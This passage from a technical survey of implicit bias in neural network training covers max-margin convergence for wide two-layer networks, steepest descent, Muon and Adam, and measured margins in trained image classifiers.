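- The network has two layers and infinitely many hidden neurons. Each neuron's contribution has degree 2 in its weights, and for every neuron there is another with exactly the opposite output.
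- The loss has an exponential tail.
- The contributions are differentiable, with gradients that change at a bounded rate, and satisfy a mild geometric condition that polynomial pieces always meet. The network can also fit any labels on the training inputs.
- The initial neurons cover every direction. Gaussian starting weights do this.
- The example weights q converge.
- The distribution of squared length over directions converges.

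Chizat and Bach assume the last two and call proving them an open question. The condition on the initial neurons is also essential, because if all neurons start out identical, they stay identical and the network behaves like a single neuron.

Under these conditions, the margin of a wide enough finite network also ends up as close to γ₁ as desired. The theorem does not specify the width or training time required.

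The differentiability requirement excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows squared ReLUs, which compute ±max(0, u·x)² with a fixed sign. For ReLU, Chizat and Bach prove a separate result for a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, because averaging over such inputs smooths out the kinks. The incoming weights start uniformly distributed on the sphere and the outgoing weights are +1 or −1. Besides the two convergence assumptions, this version requires the score function and its derivatives to converge to a function with sufficiently regular level sets. Chizat and Bach call this last condition "arguably too strong" and present the result as a first step.

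### Whether training converges

Nobody appears to have proved this convergence since. Ji and Telgarsky point out that their theorem on directional convergence, which looks like a natural candidate, covers only finite networks. Its proof needs the network to be definable in an o-minimal structure, and it is unclear whether infinitely wide networks are. Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, adds that convergence of q is open even for linear classifiers in general settings.

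Related theory for losses with a finite minimum has the same gap. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend the global guarantee to smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU and to a single attention layer. They show that if the flow converges, its limit minimizes the training loss, but the existence of a limit "remains an assumption". *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (2026) proves convergence rates for infinitely wide ReLU networks, but its guarantees are local and apply to squared loss with inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, so they do not establish convergence for classification.

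### Training only the output layer

If the incoming weights stay at their random starting values, only the outgoing weights learn. The network is then a linear classifier whose inputs are the hidden neurons' outputs, and gradient descent maximizes the margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the outgoing weights. As the number of neurons grows, the inner product of two examples' hidden outputs, suitably scaled, approaches a fixed function of the two inputs:

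k(x, x′) = average over random u of max(0, u·x) max(0, u·x′)

This is a kernel, so the limit is a kernel support vector machine. Without assuming that training converges, Chizat and Bach prove that the gap between the largest possible margin and that of the best classifier found so far shrinks like 1/√t.

The two kinds of training favor different functions because they penalize reliance on a few neurons differently. Suppose 10,000 hidden neurons have incoming weights of length 1, and the outgoing weights have a fixed total. Putting the whole total on one neuron makes the kernel's norm 100 times as large as spreading it evenly does. When both layers learn, the minimum sum of squared weights is the same for both choices. Training both layers can therefore find a large margin that depends on a few well-chosen neurons, which the kernel method would penalize heavily.

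### Finite networks with enough directions

Ji and Telgarsky give a finite-width counterpart for squared ReLUs with fixed signs. Their directional convergence theorem applies here, so they do not have to assume convergence, but they do assume a covering condition. At some time, every neuron must be within ε of its final direction, and every point on the sphere must be within ε of some neuron of each sign. If every input has norm at most 1, the final margin is then within 4ε of the largest possible.

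With ε = 0.1, the covering condition requires at least 32 neurons of each sign in the plane and more than seven billion in ten dimensions. The neurons must still cover the sphere when their directions have almost settled, but training tends to gather them in a few places. An infinitely wide network that covers the sphere at the start covers it at every later time, but a finite network is not guaranteed to.

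Fixing the neurons' directions removes this difficulty. Telgarsky studies networks in which each hidden neuron can change its length but cannot rotate. If the network is wide enough, gradient flow on the exponential loss eventually reaches at least half of the largest normalized margin, with high probability and without any assumption that q converges. (The theorem says a quarter, but it measures the best margin in units twice as large.)

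The proof uses a network with the largest margin as a reference, and compares the growth of the whole trained network with that of its neurons nearest the reference directions. Whatever q is at a given moment, the reference neurons have a high average score, while the trained network grows at a rate set by its current margin. If that margin stayed too low, the neurons nearest the reference directions would keep outgrowing the network that contains them, which is impossible. The argument works even if q oscillates forever, but it needs those neurons to stay near the reference directions.

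The required width again grows exponentially with dimension. For a reference margin of 0.5, two reference neurons and a success probability of 97%, the bound requires about 700 neurons in two dimensions and 11 billion in ten. Chizat and Bach had already analyzed a similar model with fixed directions and finite steps, in which the margin approaches the largest value the available directions allow, with a gap of order (log t)/√t.

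### Separable data and small starting weights

Lyu and colleagues obtain a global maximum by restricting the data instead of requiring a wide network. They consider leaky ReLU networks with at least two hidden neurons, trained on separable data in which every example x is paired with −x, which has the opposite label.

On such data, the network with the largest margin computes a linear function. To see this, replace each neuron (u, v) by the pair (u, v) and (−u, −v), both shortened by a factor of √2. The total squared length stays the same, and the new margin on x is the average of the old margins on x and −x, so the smallest margin cannot fall. If α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs, then the outputs of each pair add up to a multiple of

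max(z, αz) − max(−z, −αz) = (1 + α)z

where z = u·x, which is linear in x. The best linear function points in the max-margin direction of the linear problem, and the network's normalized margin is (1 + α)/4 times the linear one.

Lyu and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds this solution from sufficiently small Gaussian starting weights, under mild regularity conditions. With m hidden neurons, the probability of success is at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), or 99.8% for ten neurons. The proof follows training from the start:

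- While the weights are tiny, the output is near zero and all examples have equal weight. Each neuron turns toward the average of the vectors z_i = y_i x_i or toward its opposite, depending on the sign its outgoing weight takes.
- The network then behaves almost like one with two neurons, because all the neurons with the same sign point the same way.
- The two groups turn toward the max-margin direction and its opposite.

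The probability of failure is the chance that all the neurons join the same group.

For the points (1, 2), (1, −1) and their mirror images, the average of the z_i is (1, 0.5). One group of neurons first lines up along (1, 0.5) and the other along (−1, −0.5). They later turn to (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

The last step of the proof must address the limit of infinite training, because being close to a two-neuron network at any fixed time does not determine that limit. Lyu and colleagues do this with a theorem for homogeneous networks of any depth. If the weight vector has a large enough norm and points close enough to a local maximum of the margin, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with the same margin.

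The result depends heavily on symmetry. Lyu and colleagues show that three extra examples can spoil any linearly separable dataset. If w* is the unit vector in its max-margin direction and p is a unit vector perpendicular to w*, the added examples are all positive and lie at

Hw*, εw* + Kp and εw* − Kp

with H and K large and ε small. The first example pulls the neurons toward w* early in training. The other two are nearly opposite each other, like the two examples in the ReLU counterexample, and the best network would treat them separately. From small starting weights, gradient flow instead converges to a function that is a single leaky ReLU along w*. Its decision boundary is a straight line (a plane in higher dimensions), and its margin is smaller than the best. With m hidden neurons, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m). Wider networks are therefore more likely to end up at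 the worse solution, provided that the starting weights are small enough.

Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert had earlier analyzed ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) defines data as orthogonally separable when examples with the same label have positive inner products and examples with different labels do not. The points (1, 2), labeled +1, and (−1, 1), labeled −1, are not orthogonally separable because their inner product is 1.

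On orthogonally separable data, small starting weights lead to two separate groups of neurons, one for each class. According to *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025), each group then behaves like a two-layer linear network trained on its own class and converges to that class's max-margin direction. For positive examples at (2, 1) and (1, 2) and a negative one at (−1, 0), the result is proportional to

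max(0, (x1 + x2)/3) − max(0, −x1)

which has a margin of exactly 1 on all three. Lyu and colleagues show that every KKT point is a global maximum on such data, so here training has no worse KKT points to avoid.

### Escaping a bad KKT point from ordinary starting weights

Small starting weights let all the neurons line up before the network has fitted anything. Telgarsky shows that wide ReLU networks with standard random weights can avoid some of the suboptimal solutions that result. The data are positive examples in two narrow groups at least 135 degrees apart, plus one more point. The best linear classifier is a KKT point for networks of every width, but with enough neurons, gradient flow ends with a strictly larger margin. Lyu and colleagues' three added examples create a similar geometry but lead to the opposite outcome, which suggests that the size of the starting weights matters as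 well as the data. However, the two theorems also differ in width and activation function, so they do not isolate the effect of the starting weights' size.

The escape follows from a more general guarantee. Let γ₀ be the margin that a linear classifier could achieve if its features were the derivatives of an infinitely wide network's output with respect to its weights, taken at their random starting values. If the width is at least of order 1/γ₀², up to a factor of the squared logarithm of the number of examples, gradient flow eventually reaches a smoothed margin of at least γ₀²/4096 and stays at or above that value. Lyu and Li's theorem, by contrast, does not rule out arbitrarily small margins.

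The guaranteed margin is positive but can be tiny. Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates, each 0.1 or −0.1, and the label is the sign of the product of two of them. Telgarsky shows that γ₀ is at least 0.0002, which guarantees a margin of about 10⁻¹¹. A network with four well-placed neurons achieves a margin of about 0.018.

Telgarsky proves a better guarantee for data in narrow clusters that are far enough apart. On such data, gradient flow on a wide enough network reaches at least a constant fraction of the margin of a network with one neuron pointing at each cluster. The neurons can rotate freely in this theorem, but the width must again be exponential in the dimension.

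### Exact solutions for one-dimensional inputs

For inputs on a line, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, describe every function that solves the hard-margin problem over two-layer ReLU networks of any width. They assume that the label switches at least three times along the line and that zero lies suitably between the outer switches. If the norm leaves out the hidden neurons' biases, the solutions are exactly the functions made of straight pieces that meet two conditions:

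- At the two examples on either side of each label switch, the function equals the labels, +1 or −1.
- It bends only within the inner runs of examples with the same label, downward in positive runs and upward in negative ones.

Usually infinitely many functions qualify. If the norm includes the biases, only one does, and it has a single bend in each inner run. No function that classifies every example with a positive margin has fewer bends.

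Take inputs at −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The best function falls from 1 to −1, rises to 1 and falls again to −1, with slopes of −2, 1 and −2. Without penalized biases, the smallest value of half the squared norm is the sum of the changes in slope, 3 + 3 = 6. Four neurons achieve it:

2.5 max(0, −x − 1) − 0.5 max(0, 1 − x) + 0.5 max(0, x + 1) − 2.5 max(0, x − 1)

Here each coefficient is the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which have equal absolute values.

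Drabik and colleagues also find KKT points on this dataset with values of 7 and 11, so a stationary point can be far from optimal even in one dimension. Adding a skip connection, a term a₀x + b₀ whose parameters do not count toward the norm, leaves the best functions unchanged but makes every KKT point a global optimum. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, reversing a neuron changes the output only by a linear function, which the skip connection can absorb without increasing the norm. This allows improvements that would otherwise require changing several neurons at once.

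The skip connection also makes the network nonhomogeneous, so Lyu and Li's theorem no longer shows that gradient flow reaches a KKT point of this problem. The result therefore describes the problem that unregularized training might solve, but does not prove that it does. Drabik and colleagues do prove a version for training with a sufficiently weak explicit penalty on the weights. In that case, with the skip connection, every stationary point of the penalized loss that classifies all the data correctly is a global minimum.

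Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, solve a smaller problem completely enough to follow gradient descent with large steps. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, which no linear classifier can separate even with an intercept. The network has three parameters:

f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g

It classifies all three points correctly only if |w| > |b|. In that region, the margins are |w| + b + g on the outer points and −2max(0, b) − g on the middle one. The second expression is the smaller of −g and −2b − g, so the hard-margin problem has three linear constraints on (|w|, b, g):

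|w| + b + g ≥ 1, −g ≥ 1 and −2b − g ≥ 1

The problem becomes convex once |w| replaces w, and its solution is (2, 0, −1). The best classifier is 2|x| − 1, with boundaries halfway between the middle point and its neighbors.

For a constant step size η, Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the weights stay in the region |w| > |b|, then

(|w|, b, g) = (2, 0, −1) log t + (log(η²/3), 0, log(3/η)) + o(1)

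where o(1) stands for terms that go to zero. The loss approaches 5/(ηt). One sufficient condition for staying in the region is to start there with η at most |w|/2, which allows steps large enough for the loss to go up and down. The limit has b = 0, exactly where the middle example switches both neurons on or off, so the proof has to handle an activation pattern that may keep changing.

Gradient descent does not always reach the region. If b falls to −|w| or below, both neurons output zero on all three inputs. Training can then change only g, and the loss never drops below log(27/4), about 1.91. Within the region, steps that grow in proportion to |w| lead to the same max-margin direction. If the constant of proportionality κ is small enough, they also reduce the loss faster, to about 1/(κt log t).

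## Other optimizers and the margins they maximize

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length, and the margin it maximizes is relative to Euclidean length too. In 2017, Soudry and colleagues already warned that this preference is specific to gradient descent and that an optimizer such as Adam would change it. A single example, z = (2, 1), shows how. On the exponential loss, the negative gradient points along (2, 1) at every w, and three optimizers that start from w = 0 use it differently:

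- Gradient descent moves along (2, 1).
- Sign descent keeps only the sign of each coordinate and moves along (1, 1).
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative and moves along (1, 0).

The table shows the margin of each direction divided separately by three norms of the weights: the Euclidean norm, the largest absolute weight (the ℓ∞ norm) and the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm).

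| Optimizer | Direction | Euclidean margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each optimizer maximizes the margin under the norm that limits its steps. If no weight may change by more than 1, the loss falls most when every weight changes by the full 1, which is sign descent. If the sizes of the changes may add up to at most 1, the loss falls most when only the steepest coordinate changes, which is coordinate descent.

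The norms sometimes agree. On the two points (1, 2) and (1, −1), margins of at least 1 require w1 ≥ 1, so (1, 0) is the shortest solution under all three norms and the best direction for all three optimizers.

### Steepest descent under any norm

Steepest descent with respect to a norm ‖·‖ moves along the vector v that minimizes ∇L·v + ½‖v‖². The length of v in this norm is the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm ‖g‖_* is the largest value of u·g over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. For a single example, the largest margin that weights of norm at most 1 can achieve is the dual norm of the example. For the example (2, 1), this margin is 2.24 under the Euclidean norm, 3 under the ℓ∞ norm and 2 under the ℓ1 norm.

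Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that steepest descent on the exponential loss maximizes the margin under its own norm. The theorem holds for every norm, every separable dataset and every starting point if the steps are small enough. Their proof generalizes Telgarsky's proof for boosting, which is a form of coordinate descent. It repeats the ratio argument, but measures distance in the chosen norm and the gradient in the dual norm. If γ is the largest margin under the chosen norm, then ‖∇L‖_* ≥ γL, so in the limit of small steps −log L rises by at least γ per unit of distance.

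The weights also converge in direction if only one direction has the largest margin. Under a norm with flat sides, several directions can tie for the largest margin. For the single example (1, 0), every direction (1, b) with |b| ≤ 1 has an ℓ∞ margin of 1, and the theorem does not determine which of them sign descent approaches.

The result depends on the loss having no minimum. With squared loss, training converges to finite weights, so the effect of the early steps may persist. Gunasekar and colleagues found that steepest descent on this loss can fail to reach the smallest-norm solution that fits the data perfectly, even as the step size approaches zero. Their example used two data points with three features each and the ℓ_{4/3} norm.

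For homogeneous networks of degree L, *Flavors of Margin* proves a counterpart of Lyu and Li's theorem for steepest descent with infinitely small steps. The smoothed margin, measured in the optimizer's norm instead of the Euclidean norm, never decreases, and the limit directions are KKT points of the margin maximization problem in that norm. Ji's short proof that the margin is monotone needs little change, because θ·∇S ≤ ‖θ‖‖∇S‖_* by the definition of the dual norm, where S is again the negative logarithm of the loss.

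The KKT part was harder to prove. A 2025 version covered only norms whose square is smooth, which left out sign descent and coordinate descent. The current proof covers every norm but does not bound how far the weights are from a KKT point at any finite time. The terminology can be confusing because *Flavors of Margin* names each margin after the dual norm, so sign descent maximizes the "ℓ1 margin" there. The name refers to the norm that measures distance to the decision boundary. For example, the point (2, 1) is at ℓ1 distance 3 from the boundary of the classifier (1, 1).

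### Spectral descent and Muon

The weights of a network layer form a matrix, and some norms depend on that structure. We can write any matrix G as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, the singular values, are positive. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries.

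Steepest descent under the spectral norm, or spectral descent, moves along UVᵀ, which is the gradient with every singular value set to 1. Sign descent similarly sets the size of every coordinate to 1. Suppose the only example is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1. The margin is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the weight matrix and the example, divided here by the weight matrix's spectral norm. Spectral descent moves along the identity matrix, which has a margin of 4, while sign descent moves along the matrix of all ones, which has a margin of 3.

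A linear classifier for several classes is a matrix with one row per class. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that spectral descent on the cross-entropy loss maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm. With step lengths that shrink like 1/√t, the gap to the maximum margin is of order (log t)/√t. Cross-entropy couples the classes, which made the proof difficult, so in the analysis they replaced the loss with the average probability that the classifier assigns to wrong labels. This quantity bounds both the size of the gradient and the error from a finite step. The same argument covers sign descent and steepest descent in a family of other norms. A later version of the paper, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, adds momentum and so covers an idealized form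 of Muon, an optimizer now popular for training large language models.

Muon in practice is only approximately spectral descent, because computing UVᵀ exactly is expensive for large matrices. It divides the gradient G by ‖G‖_F + ε, where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then applies a polynomial to the singular values five times:

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

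This brings most singular values close to 1, but not the very small ones. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, October 2026) proves that this changes the direction Muon converges to. With a fixed number of iterations and a fixed positive ε, it is the same direction as for gradient descent on separable data, the one with the largest Frobenius margin.

This happens because the gradient goes to zero while ε does not. Once G is much smaller than ε, dividing by ‖G‖_F + ε no longer normalizes it, so all the singular values that enter the polynomial are tiny. Near zero the polynomial roughly multiplies its input by 3.4445, so five iterations multiply it by about 485, and the update is close to 485G/ε, which is a gradient descent step. The error in each step is of order ‖G‖_F², and these errors have a finite sum over training. Muon therefore stays within a bounded distance of a gradient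 descent path, which does not affect the limit direction because the weights grow without bound.

It is unclear how relevant this limit is to real training. With the default ε of 10⁻⁷, the multiplication is accurate only when the singular values of the gradient are well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem also requires very small steps. For the logistic loss without momentum, the default settings allow a step size of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ if no example has norm above 1. The step-size condition may be stricter than necessary. In an experiment on the single example diag(2, 1), Wu and colleagues used a step size of 0.05, far above their bound for the exponential loss, and the weights still approached the Frobenius direction.

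Removing ε is not enough to restore the spectral margin. For diag(2, 1), the spectral direction has equal diagonal entries, and the Frobenius direction has entries in the ratio 2 to 1. Five iterations without ε give a ratio of about 0.62, so the smaller entry of diag(2, 1) gets the larger weight and neither margin is maximized. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin with a simpler polynomial, (3s − s³)/2, by letting the number of iterations grow like log t, reaching 69 at step one million. For Muon's polynomial, their recovery theorem requires an ε that depends on the gradient and on random numbers, and the case of a fixed ε remains open.

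### Momentum

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past gradients. With the common setting β1 = 0.9, each step multiplies the old average by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the new gradient, so the average covers about the last ten steps. If the gradient changes little over those steps, momentum should not affect the limit.

How much the gradient changes between steps depends on the step size and the degree L. If the optimizer moves by about t^α at step t, with α above −1, the weights grow like t^(α+1) and the margins like t^(L(α+1)). At α = 1/L − 1, the margins grow in proportion to t, so the gradient of an exponential-tailed loss shrinks by a roughly constant factor at every step. For smaller α, this factor approaches 1, and the running average becomes a good substitute for the gradient.

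*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that the limit direction of steepest descent with momentum, as without momentum, is a KKT point of the margin maximization problem for the optimizer's own norm. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable, L-homogeneous network, weights that converge to a direction with a positive margin, and step sizes that decay faster than t^(1/L − 1) but still have an infinite sum. When exact Muon trains all the weight matrices of a network at once, the norm is the largest spectral norm among them.

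People often train the weights that are not part of a matrix with Adam. The paper shows that the two step sizes then become part of the norm, which is the larger of

(η_Adam/η_Muon) × (largest spectral norm) and (largest absolute value of the other weights)

Halving Adam's step size thus makes the matrix weights count half as much, and can change which solution has the largest margin.

### Adam and its stability constant

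Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction that matters only early in training, its step is

−η m/(√v + ε)

Adam's default values are usually β1 = 0.9 for m, β2 = 0.999 for v, and 10⁻⁸ for the stability constant ε. If all three were zero, m/√v would be the sign of the gradient, and Adam would be sign descent.

The first theorems on Adam nevertheless showed a Euclidean bias. In 2021, Bohan Wang and colleagues proved that, for homogeneous networks, a version of Adam without momentum in m converges to KKT points of the Euclidean problem, as gradient descent does. The reason is the same as for Muon. As the gradient goes to zero, √v eventually becomes much smaller than ε, so the step approaches −ηm/ε. Later papers set ε to zero because in practice it is usually negligible throughout training. In 2024, Chenyang Zhang,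 Difan Zou and Yuan Cao proved that Adam without ε maximizes the ℓ∞ margin for linear classifiers. Fan and colleagues extended this to several classes, with a margin gap of order 1/t^(1/3) that does not depend on the number of classes.

Both results can describe the same training run at different times. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (September 2026) derives these times for a fixed small ε. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, Adam's updates become gradient-like after about log²(1/ε) steps, up to a constant factor, when the classifier still nearly maximizes the ℓ∞ margin. Its Euclidean margin exceeds that of every ℓ∞-optimal classifier only after a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, and the number needed to reach the larger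 Euclidean margin is exponential in such a power.

A rough calculation for z = (2, 1) shows how far the direction of the weights lags behind the change in the updates. Suppose Adam follows sign descent until the loss equals ε = 10⁻⁸, then switches abruptly to gradient descent with step size η/ε. At the switch, the weights are about (6.1, 6.1), and the step sizes η so far add up to 6.1. Reaching the direction (3, 2), partway from (1, 1) to (2, 1), requires weights of about (18.4, 12.3). By then the loss is 5 × 10⁻²², and the step sizes add up to about 4 × 10¹². The direction changes slowly because the total contribution of gradient descent has to become large relative to the weights that sign descent built up.

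In the paper's experiments with 64 examples in 128 dimensions and ε = 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the gap in the Euclidean margin remained when the updates were within about 6% of pure gradient steps. *Flavors of Margin* reports the same two phases for two-layer networks trained on pairs of MNIST digits. Adam with default settings first increased the ℓ∞ margin and switched to the Euclidean margin only after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷. The theory without ε therefore looks more relevant to most training runs.

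### Adam's step size schedule

Setting ε to zero does not always make Adam behave like sign descent. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed in November 2026 that the outcome depends on how fast the step size decays. They study a continuous-time version of Adam with step sizes proportional to t^α on homogeneous networks of degree L, and find three regimes:

| Exponent α | What the limit direction maximizes, in the KKT sense | Further conditions |
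|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | The ℓ∞ margin | The network is smooth and the weights converge in direction |
| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | The ℓ∞ margin | The gradient converges to a direction with no zero coordinate |
| Above 1/L − 1/2 | A weighted Euclidean margin whose weights depend on the training path | None |

All three results assume that the loss goes to zero and that the normalized margin stays above some positive number. The extra condition in the middle regime is restrictive. For instance, a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every training example violates it because its gradient is zero. It is an open question whether the ℓ∞ bias holds in that regime without the condition.

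For a three-layer network, the two thresholds are about −0.67 and −0.17. A constant step size (α = 0) is in the last regime whenever L exceeds 2, which includes every ReLU network with at least three layers. A step size proportional to 1/√t is never in that regime, because 1/L − 1/2 is always greater than −1/2.

### How Adam's rescaling freezes

The first threshold, 1/L − 1, also appeared in the discussion of momentum. Below it, m stays close to the gradient and √v stays close to the gradient's absolute value, so Adam approximates sign descent.

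Above it, v cannot shrink fast enough to track the gradient, because a running average can shrink by at most a factor of β2 per step. If the gradient shrinks faster than √β2 per step, √v becomes large relative to m, and Adam's steps get shorter until the two are in balance again. Gronich and Vardi prove that the loss therefore falls roughly like β2^(t/2), whatever the schedule. With β2 = 0.999, that is a factor of 10 about every 4,600 steps.

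This rate explains the second threshold. The margins now grow in proportion to t, so the weights grow like t^(1/L) and move by only about t^(1/L − 1) per step, although the step size is t^α. The ratio m/√v must make up the difference, so it shrinks like t^(−ζ), where

ζ = α − (1/L − 1)

Dividing v by β2^t removes its steady decay. The logarithm of the rescaled v then grows at a rate proportional to g²/v, where g is the gradient, which is roughly t^(−2ζ). The total growth is finite if 2ζ > 1, or equivalently α > 1/L − 1/2. In that case the rescaled v of each weight θ_j converges to a finite number ω_j.

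From then on, Adam is gradient descent with momentum in which each weight has its own fixed factor, 1/√ω_j. Its limit directions are KKT points of the problem

minimize ½ Σ_j √ω_j θ_j² subject to every margin being at least 1

Since the total growth is finite, gradients from early in training permanently affect ω_j. Gunasekar and colleagues had found a similar effect in AdaGrad, an older optimizer that divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. On separable data that sum stays finite, so the starting point and step size can affect the limit.

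The effect appears in a linear network with one unit per layer, which multiplies u·x by a product of single weights. Let (2, 1) and (M, 0) be positive examples, with M large. Early in training, the second example can produce large gradients for u_1. Its margin then grows quickly and its gradient becomes negligible, so the late gradient for u points along (2, 1). In the limit, each u_j is proportional to the corresponding coordinate of (2, 1) divided by √ω_j. If the early gradients leave √ω_1 eight times as large as √ω_2, u converges to the direction (1, 4). Maximizing the Euclidean margin would instead give (2, 1), and maximizing the ℓ∞ margin would give (1, 1).

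Gronich and Vardi prove that any limit with 0 < u1 < u2 and positive weights in the other layers is possible on data of this kind, given a large enough M and suitable starting weights. From this they derive that no universal regularizer exists in the last regime. Suppose some function R(θ) could replace the squared norm, so that for every dataset and every starting point, the limit was a KKT point of minimizing R subject to the margin constraints. Only the example (2, 1) has the smallest margin at these limits, so the gradient of R would have to be parallel to the gradient of that example's margin at all of them. R would then be constant on the whole surface where this margin equals 1. Varying the data connects such surfaces until they cover the entire space, so R would be constant everywhere and minimizing it would not favor any solution over another.

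For deep linear networks of any width, they prove the same for every convex R, which rules out the square of any norm. A nonconvex regularizer for wide networks remains possible, but it would have to be constant on networks with one unit per layer.

They tested the three regimes on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 MNIST digits as even or odd. With ε = 0, tiny starting weights and training down to a loss of 10⁻²⁰, the step-size schedule t^(−0.7) gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, followed by t^(−0.5) and t^(−0.3), while t^(−0.1) and a constant step size gave the smallest. The loss fell at the predicted rate for every schedule except t^(−0.7), where it fell more slowly, also as predicted. With standard starting weights and ε = 10⁻⁸, the ℓ∞ margins kept the same order until the end of training, even after ε began to affect the steps.

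### Training on one example at a time

These results for Adam assume that every step uses the gradient of the full training set. Beomhan Baek, Minhak Song and Chulhee Yun showed in 2026 that Adam without ε can have a different bias on linear classifiers when it processes one example at a time. In an extreme case, it converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction.

This is possible because the batch size changes the order in which Adam squares and adds gradients. On the full training set, Adam adds the examples' gradients and then squares the sum. With one example at a time, it squares each gradient separately, so gradients with opposite signs no longer cancel in v. If all the coordinates within each example have the same absolute value, each squared gradient is equal in every coordinate, and so is v. Dividing by √v then changes the length of the step but not its direction. If β2 is also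 close to 1, v changes little during a pass through the data, and the steps of one pass add up to approximately a gradient descent step.

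## Margins measured in trained networks

Most measurements of margins in trained networks use small image classifiers, and the best-known ones date from 2017 to 2020. The researchers kept training long after the networks had fit the data, because the theorems describe what happens once training error reaches zero.

### Validation loss and validation error

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They used the cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a constant step size, and tracked the results on held-out validation images:

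| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Growing weights can cause this, as they can in a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 18 of 20 images right, with a margin of 3 on each of those and −3 on the other two. The average logistic loss is 0.35. If the weights then grow until all margins triple, and a small change in their direction also corrects one of the two errors, the error rate halves but the loss rises to 0.45. The remaining error now contributes a loss of about 9 instead of 3, while the loss on the correct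 images was already too small to fall much.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the margin itself improves, because Soudry and colleagues did not measure it. They inferred only that "some sort of margin" might be increasing. Most of the drop in validation error came before epoch 400, when the network still made a few training errors. Over the next 3,600 epochs, validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The norm of the last layer grew roughly logarithmically, by about 2 for each doubling of the training time, as in the linear theory. That theory would apply exactly to the last layer if its input features stopped changing.

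### The normalized margin after fitting

In 2019, Lyu and Li measured the normalized margin in two versions of a four-layer convolutional network, trained on MNIST using stochastic gradient descent without momentum. One version had biases in every layer, and the other had them only in the first layer, which keeps the network homogeneous. They normalized the smallest margin by dividing it by the product of the layers' norms instead of ‖θ‖^L.

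With a constant step size of 0.01, both networks fitted the training data after about 100 epochs. Their normalized margins then kept rising, but only to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. (The numbers are tiny because the product of the layer norms is large.)

Progress was slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Lyu and Li therefore tried a step size equal to a multiplier divided by the current average loss, much like normalized gradient descent. If an epoch reduced the loss, they raised the multiplier by about 15%. Otherwise they lowered it by about 7% and tried again. For the homogeneous network, this gave:

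| Epoch | Training loss | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.57 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸¹ | 11.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The final margin was more than six times the margin reached with constant steps. The margin also rose in the network with biases in every layer, and in versions of VGGNet-16, a deeper convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without those biases. Lyu and Li's theorems do not cover stochastic gradients, finite steps on ReLU networks or biases in later layers, so the margin seems to grow under broader conditions than the theorems assume.

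Even at a loss of 10⁻⁸⁸¹, the network is far from the limit the theorems describe. The normalized margin grew by a factor of 2.6 between epochs 935 and 10,000, and the table doesn't show where it would level off.

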